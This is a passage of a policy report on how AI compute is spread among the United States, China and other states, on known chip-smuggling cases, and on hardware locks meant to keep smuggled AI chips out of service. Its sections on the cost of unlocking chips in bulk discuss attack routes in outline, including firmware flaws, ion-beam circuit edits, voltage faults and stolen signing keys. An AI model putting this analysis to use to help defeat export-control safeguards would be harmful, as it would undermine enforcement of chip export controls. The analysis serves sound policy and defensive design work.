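Later estimates are higher. In October 2026, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put China's compute at 4.6 million H100e, including about 1 million rented abroad, and expected 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from November, says that rented chips provide about 1.2 million H100e, roughly a fifth of China's supply and a third of the compute it considers usable for training the most advanced models. Those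 shares imply a total of around 6 million H100e, of which about 3.6 million is usable for such training. ChinaTalk had changed its model since April, so the increase from 2.8 million reflects both real growth and a new method of counting.

Chinese officials measure AI computing capacity in exaflops, each equal to 10^18 operations a second. Liu Wenqiang, of the China Center for Information Industry Development, said that the country had 2,592 exaflops at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026). That equals about 2.6 million H100e if officials count 16-bit operations, of which an H100 performs about 10^15 a second, or about half as many if they count 8-bit operations. The market research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur projected almost the same total for 2026, 2,576.5 exaflops,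 as reported in Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*.

Most of these estimates fall between 3 and 6 million H100e for late 2026. Even the top of that range is about an eighth of a world stock of 50 million.

### Lesser states

Nobody publishes a reliable total for most lesser states, but the share left after subtracting those of the United States and China sets an upper limit. According to customs data summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries together received about 18%, which would be 3.6 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025.

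The share of computing power held by countries other than the United States and China seems to be shrinking. The United States received 60% to 63% of new compute in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reproduces Epoch's data. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers only large installations, found that the United States had about 75% of their capacity and China 15%, leaving 10% for everyone else. Britain, Germany and Japan had very little. The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses Epoch's data on large clusters, treats the Chinese numbers as a lower bound, so the other countries' true share of large installations could be even smaller.

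Lesser states control only some of the chips on their soil. American companies own data centres in many countries, and Chinese companies rent others. ChinaTalk counted about 700,000 H100-equivalents that came online between January and October 2026 at sites in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia, where the tenants are probably Chinese. That is more than xAI was using at the end of 2025.

The best public figures for the Gulf come from American export approvals. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. Zakaria counts the B200, an earlier chip of the same Blackwell generation, as 2.5 H100e. At that rate, each approval comes to about 88,000 H100e. The approvals do not show how many chips the companies have installed, and they leave out American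 companies' data centres in the region.

The limited evidence on the Emirates' computing power will soon shrink, because analysts will no longer be able to track the country's chip purchases by adding up export licences. The United States has moved the Emirates to its most trusted group of export destinations, which lets the Emirati government, G42 and several American firms import advanced chips without individual licences, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*.

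A ranking on the chart-sharing site Voronoi gives much larger figures, but several are impossible. It lists the Emirates at more than 23 million H100e from about 188,000 chips, which would make each chip as powerful as about 120 H100s. No such chip exists. The figures for Saudi Arabia (7 million H100e from 54,000 chips) and South Korea (5.1 million from about 20,000) are impossible for the same reason. The most likely explanation is that the ranking includes planned data centres in its computing power totals but counts only existing chips. Its figure for India, 1.2 million H100e from almost half a million chips, is physically possible, but the same ranking gives China only 400,000 H100e, so India's total remains highly uncertain.

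There appears to be no public estimate of how much computing power Russia, Iran or North Korea holds. They cannot legally buy advanced American chips, so whatever chips they have probably came through smugglers or from China, and customs records would not show most of them.

Smugglers hold chips only until they can deliver them. No one has estimated how much computing power criminal or terrorist groups use. A group that needed a few hundred chips could probably rent them without appearing in any of these statistics.

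The table below lists the estimates by actor. Its rows overlap and do not add up to a world total, because the laboratories rent from the hyperscalers, smuggled chips are also part of China's supply, and most of the companies' chips are in the United States.

| Actor | Owns or holds (H100e) | Uses (H100e) | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies: five US hyperscalers | About 14 million | Unknown; they rent out a large part | End of 2025, Epoch AI |
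| Companies: five leading US developers | OpenAI and Anthropic own very little | About 6.1 million together | End of 2025, Epoch AI |
| Smugglers | 660,000 taken into China (290,000 to 1.6 million) | No estimate | Total through 2025, Epoch AI |
| Lesser states: Emirates and Saudi Arabia | Up to about 88,000 each approved for G42 and Humain | No reliable estimate | Approval, not delivery, Commerce Department |
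| Lesser states: India | No reliable estimate | No reliable estimate | None |
| Lesser states: Russia, Iran, North Korea | No public estimate | No public estimate | None |
| All countries except the US and China | At most about 3.6 million on their soil | Unknown; includes American and Chinese users | 18% of supply since 2022, Epoch AI |
| Top powers: China | Just over 1 million, without smuggled chips | 2.8 million (1.8 to 4.8 million), with smuggled and rented chips | Owned: end of 2025, Epoch AI; used: April 2026, ChinaTalk |
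| Top powers: United States | About 14 million on its soil | No estimate for the government itself | 72% of supply since 2022, Epoch AI |

### How many chips a frontier model takes

Whether 88,000 H100e is enough to be frontier-relevant depends on whether an actor wants to train a model or only run one. For training, the time a run takes follows from the number of operations in it:

days = total operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second × utilisation × 86,400)

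The last number is the number of seconds in a day. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision that developers have commonly used for training. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and from other chips, so suppose they achieve 40% of that speed.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2×10^25 operations to train. Ten thousand H100s would perform 4×10^18 operations a second and complete the training in about 58 days. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5×10^26 operations by Epoch's estimate. That would take 100,000 H100s about 145 days, or 10,000 of them about four years.

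By this measure, the chips in either Gulf approval could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about five and a half months, if the company put them all in one place and used them for nothing else. A new American rule requires licences for data centres that rent to Chinese companies and are larger than roughly 760 H100s. A cluster of that size would need about two years for a run the size of GPT-4's.

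The computing power needed to train a frontier model keeps rising. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the compute used to train the most notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010. If that rate held after Grok 4, a frontier training run in mid-2026 would need about 2×10^27 operations, which would take 400,000 H100s roughly five months. A buyer whose cluster could train a frontier model in 2025 could already be well behind.

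The bar may need to be higher than this arithmetic suggests, because a developer also needs chips for experiments. Epoch found that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. The bar could also be lower, because a developer that copies others can manage with much less compute. The Institute for Progress estimated that the United States has about 16 times as much training compute as China, yet the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. It attributes this narrow gap partly to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

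Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. Corvino's estimate of 237,000 H100e covered every AI service in China at once. An actor that stole a model's weights, or downloaded publicly released ones, could run the model for its own purposes on a tiny fraction of that.

### Why national totals mislead

At the same 40% utilisation, 2.8 million H100e could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about five days. Nobody in China could do this, because several competing companies own the chips and use many of them to serve customers. Corvino estimates that inference needed more than three times as many chips as training.

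China's chips are also poorly matched. They include Nvidia A100s from before the export controls, H20s that are good for inference but slow for training, smuggled chips from newer generations, and several designs from Huawei and its domestic competitors. Developers can split a training run across different chips, but the run then tends to go at the speed of the slowest. Zakaria adds that smuggled chips may be hard to use in large clusters because Nvidia won't service them if they fail.

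China's compute is also spread over many sites. Officials count 52 centres in the country with more than 10,000 AI chips each. One large example is Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which has about 81,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. If Huawei used the entire site for one training run, and its chips achieved the assumed 40%, the run would take about six months to match the compute used to train Grok 4. Epoch estimates that Horinger has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre in Tennessee.

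In April, ChinaTalk analyst Zakaria thought that Chinese companies probably couldn't use rented chips for large training runs because of the delay in communicating with data centres abroad. A reader correctly objected that the delay hardly matters for training, because the chips mostly communicate with each other and not with China. By November, ChinaTalk was counting rented clusters of more than 2,000 chips as usable for frontier work. Rented chips tend to be newer and in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones, so they make up a larger share of China's usable compute than of its total.

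The American total also overstates what any one actor can use. About 14 million H100e are in the United States, but the largest single developer was using 1.7 million at the end of 2025, and OpenAI used about half of that to serve its users. A government could order companies to pool their chips, as either top power might in wartime, but linking data centres in different places or moving the hardware would take months. The national total is therefore closer to what a top power could mobilise in an emergency than to what anyone there can use today.

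### How much of this compute safeguards could reach

The share of computing power that safeguards could reach depends on whose chips the government wants to control. If it wants to enforce export controls, it is not targeting American companies' chips at home, and a top power protects the chips already in China. That leaves the roughly 18% of compute in other countries, though data on large installations alone suggest a share closer to a tenth. Adding Epoch's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China raises the upper figure to about a fifth of the compute sold by the end of 2025, or a little over 4 million H100e. Some of that compute belongs to American companies that would comply anyway.

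Smuggled and rented chips made up 1.5 million of the 2.8 million H100e that Zakaria counts for China, so slightly more than half of China's compute came through smugglers or cloud companies abroad. Safeguards that work only against those weaker actors could therefore reduce a top power's supply without having to withstand attacks by its laboratories. For smuggled chips, this holds only if the chip stops working, or its absence sets off an investigation, before someone in China unlocks it. A location check doesn't help with rented chips, because they are where they are supposed to be.

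The reachable compute is also concentrated in a few places. Three data centres in Johor hold about 94% of the overseas capacity that Epoch tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. An agency that could verify what happens at a handful of such sites would cover most of the rented chips known to matter for frontier training.

If governments also wanted safeguards to enforce rules on their own companies, the share of compute that safeguards could cover would be far higher. It would include the 71% held by the five hyperscalers, which have too much to lose from being caught evading the safeguards. This would require safeguards in Google's and Amazon's own chips as well as Nvidia's. Google's chips alone account for nearly a fifth of the world's compute, and because Google mostly keeps them in its own data centres, export rules have given it little reason to add such features.

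Chips already in service will matter less each year. If capacity continues to grow 2.6 times a year, chips sold by the end of 2025 will provide only about 15% of the world's compute by the end of 2027. A safeguard built into every new chip would therefore cover most of the total within about two years, even if no one updated the old ones. It would not cover Chinese-made chips, which provided about a third of China's compute in Zakaria's estimate. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, so for now the gap is a large share of China's compute but a small share of the world's.

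## What it costs to unlock chips in bulk, and whether the method spreads

A usage lock keeps smuggled chips out of service only while unlocking them costs more than it earns. Attackers pay once to find a way around the lock, then pay again to unlock each chip. A smuggler with many chips can spread the first cost across them but can't reduce the second in the same way.

### A simple cost model

Call the one-off cost F, the cost per chip c and the number of chips N. Unlocking then costs F/N + c for each chip. If an attacker gains V from each unlocked chip, the work pays when

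F/N + c < V

which is the same as N > F ÷ (V − c). If c is more than V, the attacker loses money however many chips there are. If c is close to zero, a large enough stock of chips will pay for any F.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the source of the 660,000 H100e smuggling estimate, collects prices from indictments and press reports that give a rough value for V. One dealer paid about $50 million for about 2,000 chips and sold them for $103 million. That is about $25,000 a chip to buy and $51,500 to sell, a margin of about $26,500. Two other dealers on Epoch's list sold chips at similar prices, about $50,000 and $48,000 each.

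Suppose defeating the lock takes $1 billion, the budget of the attacker that Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, treats as the main threat. If the further cost of unlocking each chip, c, is zero, the attacker breaks even at about 38,000 chips. If c is $20,000, only $6,500 of the $26,500 margin on each chip is left to recover the billion, and the break-even point rises to about 154,000 chips.

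Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers took 466,000 chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Spread over all of them, $1 billion is about $2,100 a chip, or 8% of the dealer's margin. Epoch's 90% range is 211,000 to 1.09 million chips, so the cost could be from $900 to $4,700 a chip. One method probably wouldn't work on every model, but Epoch's proportions imply that roughly 280,000 of the chips were H100s and H200s, which belong to the same generation. Spread over only those, $1 billion is about $3,600 a chip.

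A single smuggler has far fewer chips over which to spread the cost than the trade as a whole. The dealer with 2,000 chips would have to recover $500,000 per chip to pay back $1 billion. Epoch assumes that vendors usually sell between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and even a vendor selling 12,000 would need $83,000 per chip. A high F therefore stops dealers who work separately, but not dealers who can buy the same method from someone else.

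Nobody has published an estimate of F for a current AI chip, and it could be far below $1 billion. On RAND's scale of attackers, a criminal group can spend about $1 million on an operation and a state-backed team about $10 million. Spread over 2,000 chips, that is $500 and $5,000 a chip. If $10 million bought a method that cost almost nothing to repeat, one dealer could cover the expense with a single deal.

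The attacker also has to spend the money before knowing whether the method will work. If a $1 billion project has a one-in-four chance of success, the gain from success must be at least $4 billion to justify the spending. With c at zero, the break-even point rises from 38,000 chips to 151,000.

### What an unlocked chip is worth

The dealer's margin of $26,500 a chip also had to cover shell companies, brokers, shipping and the risk of arrest. If those costs and a normal profit took $16,500, $10,000 would be left for unlocking. The attacker would then need to unlock 100,000 chips to break even if the per-chip cost c were zero, and could never break even if c were $20,000. In another deal on Epoch's list, the dealer bought 4,800 chips for $180 million and sold them for $230 million, a margin of about $10,400 a chip before any of these expenses.

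But a lock could also increase V. If a chip's permission expires after it reaches China, its holder has already paid for the chip and the smuggling. The holder will compare the cost of unlocking with the full price of a working chip, about $50,000 in these deals, rather than the margin. An effective lock also makes usable chips scarcer, which raises their price and lets smugglers pass some of the cost of unlocking on to buyers.

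Prices in 2026 show how large this effect can be. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips used to sell in China for about 4 million yuan ($589,000). By the middle of the year, according to Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*, it cost more than 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) there and about $400,000 in the United States, a difference of about $87,500 a chip.

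The price then almost tripled again. The Insider's *WP*, a Russian-language summary of reporting by the Washington Post, reports that sellers in Shenzhen were asking $3 million to $3.4 million for the same kind of server in late November. One trader said the price had been $2 million two months earlier. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution estimated that a similar server cost $500,000 to $600,000 in the United States, a difference of at least $300,000 per chip. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) puts the mark-up at five to six times the American price.

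The table shows how many chips a $1 billion project would have to unlock at each of these margins, if the whole margin could go towards unlocking.

| Evidence for V | Margin per chip | Break-even if c = 0 | Break-even if c = $20,000 | Break-even if c = $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dealer with 4,800 chips, Epoch AI | $10,400 | 96,000 | Never | Never |
| Dealer with 2,000 chips, Epoch AI | $26,500 | 38,000 | 154,000 | Never |
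| B300 server, mid-2026, Thubron | $87,500 | 11,400 | 14,800 | Never |
| B300 server, November 2026, The Insider | $300,000 | 3,300 | 3,600 | 5,000 |

The last row uses asking prices, some of which may not be real. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China* reports that nobody had independently verified the listings and that people in the trade warned of middlemen and scammers. The price of one server is also a poor guide to the price of hundreds. To sell 3,300 chips at $3 million a server, an attacker would need buyers willing to spend about $1.25 billion in total. The trader quoted in The Insider said tighter supply raises prices, but beyond a certain point hardly anyone buys.

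Hindustan Times links the rise to the new American licensing rule for data centres that rent to Chinese companies, which took effect on 19 November, and to Nvidia's halt on shipments to South-East Asia. Successful enforcement elsewhere therefore makes breaking a lock more profitable.

Deterrence depends on c, because a larger N spreads F over more chips but does not reduce c. But c deters a profit-seeking attacker only while it stays above V, and V rose more than tenfold between the $26,500 deal and November 2026. A design that added $20,000 to the cost of each chip would have made most of the trade on Epoch's list unprofitable, but it would barely have affected a seller at the later prices.

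Some attackers want the computing power for themselves rather than for resale, so their budget is what limits them. With a budget B, they can unlock (B − F) ÷ c chips, where F is the fixed cost of research and c is the cost of unlocking each chip. A group that has $1 billion, already has the chips and spends nothing on research can unlock 50,000 of them at $20,000 each, or 10,000 at $100,000 each. Raising c reduces the number of working chips such a group gets, whatever their resale price.

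### What makes each chip expensive to unlock

The cost of unlocking each chip includes the chips that attackers ruin along the way. Suppose attackers pay P for a chip and spend h on each attempt, which succeeds with probability s and destroys the chip if it fails. Each working chip then costs (P + h)/s, so the unlocking cost per chip is c = (P + h)/s − P. At the first dealer's purchase price of $25,000 and a 50% success rate, c is $25,000 plus twice h, which exceeds the dealer's margin once h passes $750. At the B300's prices in November 2026, an attacker could buy chips for $75,000 each in the United States, ruin four out of every five and still break even before counting the cost of the attempts.

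The other part of the cost is skilled work and machine time. The best available figures are for a different problem, physically extracting an AI model that is built permanently into a chip's circuits. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025), which proposes such a chip, puts the equipment at $500,000 to $2 million, or $5,000 to $10,000 a day to rent a facility, compared with nothing for an attack that uses existing software. These figures indicate only the order of magnitude, because reading a chip's circuits isn't the same as altering them, and an H100 would be harder to work on than many of the chips behind the figures.

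At those rents, a c of $20,000 buys two to four days in a laboratory. If each chip took two days, 10,000 chips would take 20,000 laboratory days, or a year's work for 55 laboratories. Equipping them would cost about $27 million to $110 million, well within a $1 billion budget. It would be harder to find enough people who could do the work and keep it secret. When V is very high, c may therefore matter mostly as a measure of how long each chip takes, which limits how many chips an attacker can unlock in a year.

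Locks that depend only on firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip, are a weak defence against bulk unlocking. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) proposes a lock that Nvidia could add to chips already in service through an update. Those chips could support it within a year if they verify the firmware's signature, block the reinstallation of older versions and have secure permanent memory. But the same firmware runs on every chip, so a flaw in it could let someone unlock each one in little more time than it takes to install a file.

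*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that firmware locks are meant to reduce the expected number of smuggled chips that work, not to be perfectly secure. The cost model partly supports this. Even if c, the cost of unlocking each additional chip, is close to zero, the lock still works until someone finds a flaw, and attackers with too few chips to justify the search depend on others to find it.

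Sealed enclosures, such as the one Petrie and colleagues propose for flexHEG, raise c because an attacker who tries to open one and fails can lose the chip. O'Gara and colleagues describe an enclosure whose manufacturing irregularities generate the key. If the enclosure is damaged, the chip can no longer recreate the key, even if it had no power during the attack. They also suggest embedding components in materials that are difficult to work with, to make the attack harder to industrialize.

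### Petrie's off-switch

Petrie's 2025 design leaves out the enclosure and relies on thousands of security blocks scattered across the chip. Each block generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to whoever authorises the chip. The authoriser signs a licence valid only for that number. If the signature is genuine, the block adds to its allowance, which shrinks with every operation. When the allowance runs out, the block switches off logic that might do part of an addition or decide where to send data.

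The allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. The random number is 128 bits long, so an attacker has practically no chance of seeing the same one twice and reusing an old licence.

Each block needs only the authoriser's public key, which designers would build into the circuit. The authoriser keeps the private key that signs licences, so an attacker could read every transistor on one chip without finding a key that unlocks that chip or any other.

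This answers one of Ansari's two worries about such small blocks, that attackers could read secrets from their power consumption, because the blocks hold no secrets. Ansari's other worry was that voltage spikes could make a block accept a false licence. Petrie argues that such spikes are unreliable, that the attacker would need them to work on thousands of separate circuits, and that the blocks could do their checks at random times so that one spike would not catch them all.

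Laboratories can also edit circuits with an ion beam. Petrie points out that the transistors in advanced chips are smaller than the most common ion-beam tools can resolve, and that designers could put each block's security circuits right beside the logic they control, so that an editing mistake would break the chip. Because a fault in one part of the chip spoils the whole calculation, an attacker would have to disable at least most of the blocks. If each edit succeeded 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of making 1,000 edits without a mistake would be about 37%, and the chance of making 10,000 would be about one in 22,000.

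Even if every edit succeeded and took a minute, a chip that needed 10,000 edits would occupy one machine for a week. At $5,000 to $10,000 a day for the machine, that is $35,000 to $70,000 a chip. This would have wiped out the margin in either of Epoch's deals, but not at the asking prices of November 2026. Unlocking 10,000 chips would keep about 190 machines busy for a year.

Petrie's design is meant for roughly that scale, to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips. The main threat is a secret, non-state project with $1 billion and real expertise in hardware. Such a project could spend up to $100,000 on each of 10,000 chips. The minute-long edits would cost less than that, so cost alone would not stop it. The design would have to rely on edits taking longer or often failing. Petrie also considers a more ambitious threat, a state that attacks the chips openly, but doesn't base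 the design on it.

All these figures describe an untested design. Petrie's paper reports no trial on a real chip, and the one-minute edit is only an illustration. O'Gara and colleagues note that engineers developed many existing protections for smart cards and other low-power devices and have not tested them extensively on AI chips, which draw hundreds of watts.

The blocks are also independent only against attacks that target them one at a time. An attacker who steals the authoriser's private key could issue unlimited licences to every chip that trusts it. If the random-number circuits share a flaw, one trick may defeat them all. A program might use only the parts of the chip that no block controls, and any owner could run it. In each case, c would fall from tens of thousands of dollars to almost nothing.

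Petrie suggests remedies for these weaknesses. Several parties would have to cooperate to sign a licence, and each batch of chips would have its own authorisation key, which would limit how many chips any one theft could unlock. A chip could mix several kinds of block that rely on different cryptography, or on none. Auditors would check that the blocks cover every path through the chip, and would take apart a sample of finished chips to look for alterations. These measures seem sensible, but they depend on good design and key management, and more blocks would not make up for failures in either.

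### What a strong attacker can pass on

A method spreads easily if what an attacker gains from one chip also works on others, as a stolen signing key or a firmware flaw does. Attacks on secrets unique to each chip spread much less easily, because an attacker who extracts one chip's private key can fake only that chip's location and has to extract another key for the next chip. A smuggler who learns the technique still needs the equipment and staff to use it.

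In one of Petrie's alternative designs, each block would hold its own 10,000 secret bits. The authoriser would keep a copy, and each monthly licence would reveal 50 of the bits. After five years, someone who had recorded every licence would know about half the bits. Forging the next licence would still take them about 33 million guesses, or roughly a year if the block made each guess take one second. That work would not help forge licences for other blocks.

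Anyone who finds a flaw in Nvidia's firmware has reason to keep it secret, because Nvidia can repair the flaw in later versions and chips once it learns of it. A state that wants to use the flaw for years would therefore not share it with dozens of smugglers, though the secret may leak anyway. A state has less reason for secrecy if the flaw is in the silicon of chips already sold, because Nvidia can't repair those.

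But a state could help weaker actors without sharing its method, by unlocking chips for its own companies. In China, for example, smugglers could deliver locked chips to a state workshop, which would return them in working order. The lock would then be no stronger against smugglers who supply China than it is against the Chinese state. Smugglers elsewhere would benefit only if the unlocked chips left China.

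Some chips unlocked for Chinese companies would probably reach lesser states through an existing market, even if the Chinese government never intended it. One seller in Shenzhen said Russians and Iranians had been buying Nvidia chips from him for four or five years, according to The Insider. Traders keep their stock in warehouses in Shenzhen and Hong Kong and show it only after the customer has paid.

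Unlocking chips could also be a commercial service. Chinese law doesn't prohibit selling export-controlled chips within the country, and GamersNexus' *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025) describes the trade there as simply a market. A company that found a cheap way to unlock chips could advertise for customers, at least until Beijing objected, and would have less to fear than one in a country allied with the United States. It could then recover F from the whole Chinese trade, not just from its own chips.

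Beijing might object to smugglers unlocking chips, or at least decline to help them. Thubron reports that the government has urged Chinese companies to avoid Nvidia's H20 and buy from domestic makers such as Huawei. A lock on American chips would help that campaign by making smuggled chips less reliable and confirming Chinese suspicions about foreign control. But Chinese companies still pay several times the American price for Nvidia's best chips, which suggests they find domestic chips a poor substitute. How much the state would help smugglers depends on whether officials care more about promoting domestic chips or getting Nvidia's.

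### What happened to other locked hardware

Intel's SGX, a feature that seals off part of a processor from the rest of the machine, is a discouraging example. Ansari lists several published attacks on it, including Foreshadow, Plundervolt and SGAxe. Plundervolt is the most relevant to whether a method spreads. Attackers usually need physical equipment to disturb a chip's power supply and cause errors, but the Plundervolt researchers found that software with enough privileges could do this alone, by lowering the voltage through one of the processor's own controls.

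Intel could respond with updates because most of its customers wanted SGX to work. The owner of a smuggled AI chip wants the lock to fail and has no reason to install a repair. Under the flexHEG design, the chip would stop working unless its owner regularly installed new firmware, perhaps every three months. This would force the repair on owners who had not yet broken the lock, but an attacker who had already removed the firmware check could ignore the deadline.

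O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for use in data centres. GamersNexus found independent repair shops in China that salvage valuable parts from dead circuit boards of banned GPUs and modify them by hand. These workers move components on a board without altering the circuits inside a chip, so their success doesn't show that anyone could remove Petrie's security blocks.

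It does show that a trade can survive skilled work on every unit when the product is valuable enough, and that China has the workers. This weakens the assumption that a per-chip cost c greater than zero will keep the number of unlocked chips small. A lock on a separate component, which a repair shop could replace, would add far less to the cost of unlocking each chip than a lock inside the silicon. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that components could check each other's identities and not work in new combinations, which would stop the simplest kinds of rebuilding.

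### Repair in later generations

Chip makers can also limit the damage by replacing the design. O'Gara and colleagues assume that AI chips last about three years or that a new generation arrives every two. If the maker fixes known flaws in each new generation, attackers have to pay F again. Using a wider variety of designs would also help, because a method that defeats one design would unlock only some of the chips.

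Under the cost model, a new chip generation every two years does not appear to be enough by itself. Smugglers moved roughly 280,000 H100s and H200s in two years, so an attacker who had to spend another $1 billion to break the next generation could recover it at about $3,600 a chip. Splitting the smuggled chips evenly among ten designs would leave 28,000 of each. If each design took a separate $1 billion to break, the cost would be about $36,000 a chip, more than the first dealer's margin. But knowledge gained from one design would probably make the next cheaper to break, and the chip maker would have to develop and test all ten.

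Fixing a flaw protects only new chips, and old ones can keep their value for longer than O'Gara and colleagues assume. James (2026) reported in June, in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, that five-year-old servers with Nvidia's A100 chips had tripled in price in China, to as much as $82,000, because buyers turned to older hardware after a smuggling crackdown cut the supply of newer chips. A method for unlocking an old generation could therefore become more valuable after Nvidia fixes the flaw in its current one.

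O'Gara and colleagues note that the electron microscopes used to examine circuits and the ion beams used to alter them are getting cheaper. Machine learning has also made it easier to infer secrets from a chip's physical behaviour. Smaller transistors and more layers of wiring make each new generation harder to attack, but chips already sold keep the defences they were made with.

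## Smugglers: which safeguards would have stopped the known cases

In the best-documented cases, the chips had no technical safeguard for smugglers to defeat. Prosecutors and journalists describe front companies, forged documents and unmarked boxes, but no tampering with chips. These cases therefore show what even a simple safeguard could have caught. However, they are only the cases that investigators found, and better-hidden schemes may work differently.

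### The Supermicro case

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people with diverting servers that Supermicro, a Californian company, builds around Nvidia's chips. The accused are Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder who sat on the board; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. In October, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Liaw had pleaded not guilty and that Chang had not appeared in court. Supermicro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

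The details remain allegations, summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers whose customers were in China. They allegedly told executives at a firm in South-East Asia, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers and pose as the end user. Supermicro shipped the servers to its own facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to Company-1. A logistics company allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. Other smuggled chips go to Chinese dealers, who resell them at a large mark-up.

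Company-1, the front company, bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, but some may not have reached China. Prosecutors give a specific figure for China only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth allegedly went there. They also allege that most of Company-1's servers were diverted, because it had nowhere to store or use so many. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth was diverted.

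The alleged deception began inside Supermicro. As Company-1's orders grew, Supermicro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and started audits, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly had the holds lifted. Chang allegedly found a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space.

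The conspirators also allegedly set out thousands of non-working replica servers for auditors to count. They used some for a Supermicro audit in August 2025. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker allegedly using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, was once Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation into the company. The case is much less developed than the Supermicro case, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

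The main evidence is Bloomberg's report that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued servers at Megaspeed's sites equivalent to about 86,000. The remaining 50,000 might be in China, but they might also have been in transit, in storage or at a site that Nvidia had not catalogued. Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none was diverted.

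Indonesian police raided a Megaspeed subsidiary in 2026 and found rows of racks with their GPUs removed, according to NDTV's *Alice Huang's Ties With Gaming Tycoons And Crime Syndicates*, which summarises a Financial Times investigation. Unnamed sources told the Financial Times that many of the company's chips had travelled to China through several countries over several weeks. No court has tested either claim.

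Inspections have not settled whether Megaspeed diverted Nvidia chips. American and Singaporean officials inspected its premises in 2025 but did not find enough to bring charges, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*. In December 2025 Nvidia said its own review had found no evidence of diversion, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. American authorities say Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed six months earlier. Megaspeed has since announced an audit of all its restricted GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

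### How much smuggling there is

These two cases account for most of the chips publicly reported as diverted or missing. Epoch AI lists allegations from 2024 and 2025 totaling about 282,000 H100e. Supermicro makes up about 141,000 of that and Megaspeed about 111,000, together nearly 90%.

Epoch estimates the true total in two ways. The first starts from the number of chips in these allegations, reduces it to allow for false or exaggerated reports, then increases it to allow for smuggling that nobody noticed. Epoch assumes, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, that journalists and investigators have found about a quarter of all diverted chips, but considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. At 25%, they would have missed three chips for every one they found, and at 80%, one for every four. This method gives a median of about 530,000 H100e.

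The other estimate starts from the Chinese market. Epoch multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells, then adds chips that companies smuggled without a dealer. For 2024 it assumes between 38 and 150 dealers, based on journalists' counts of sellers. The median is about 700,000 H100e, and the range is wider because both the number of dealers and their sales are uncertain.

Epoch's published figure of 660,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, combines the two estimates. It is roughly 3% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and a third of China's. Combining the estimates narrows the range, which is justified only if their errors are largely independent. The errors are partly independent, but some chips are probably counted in both estimates, once when they leave a supplier and again when a dealer sells them.

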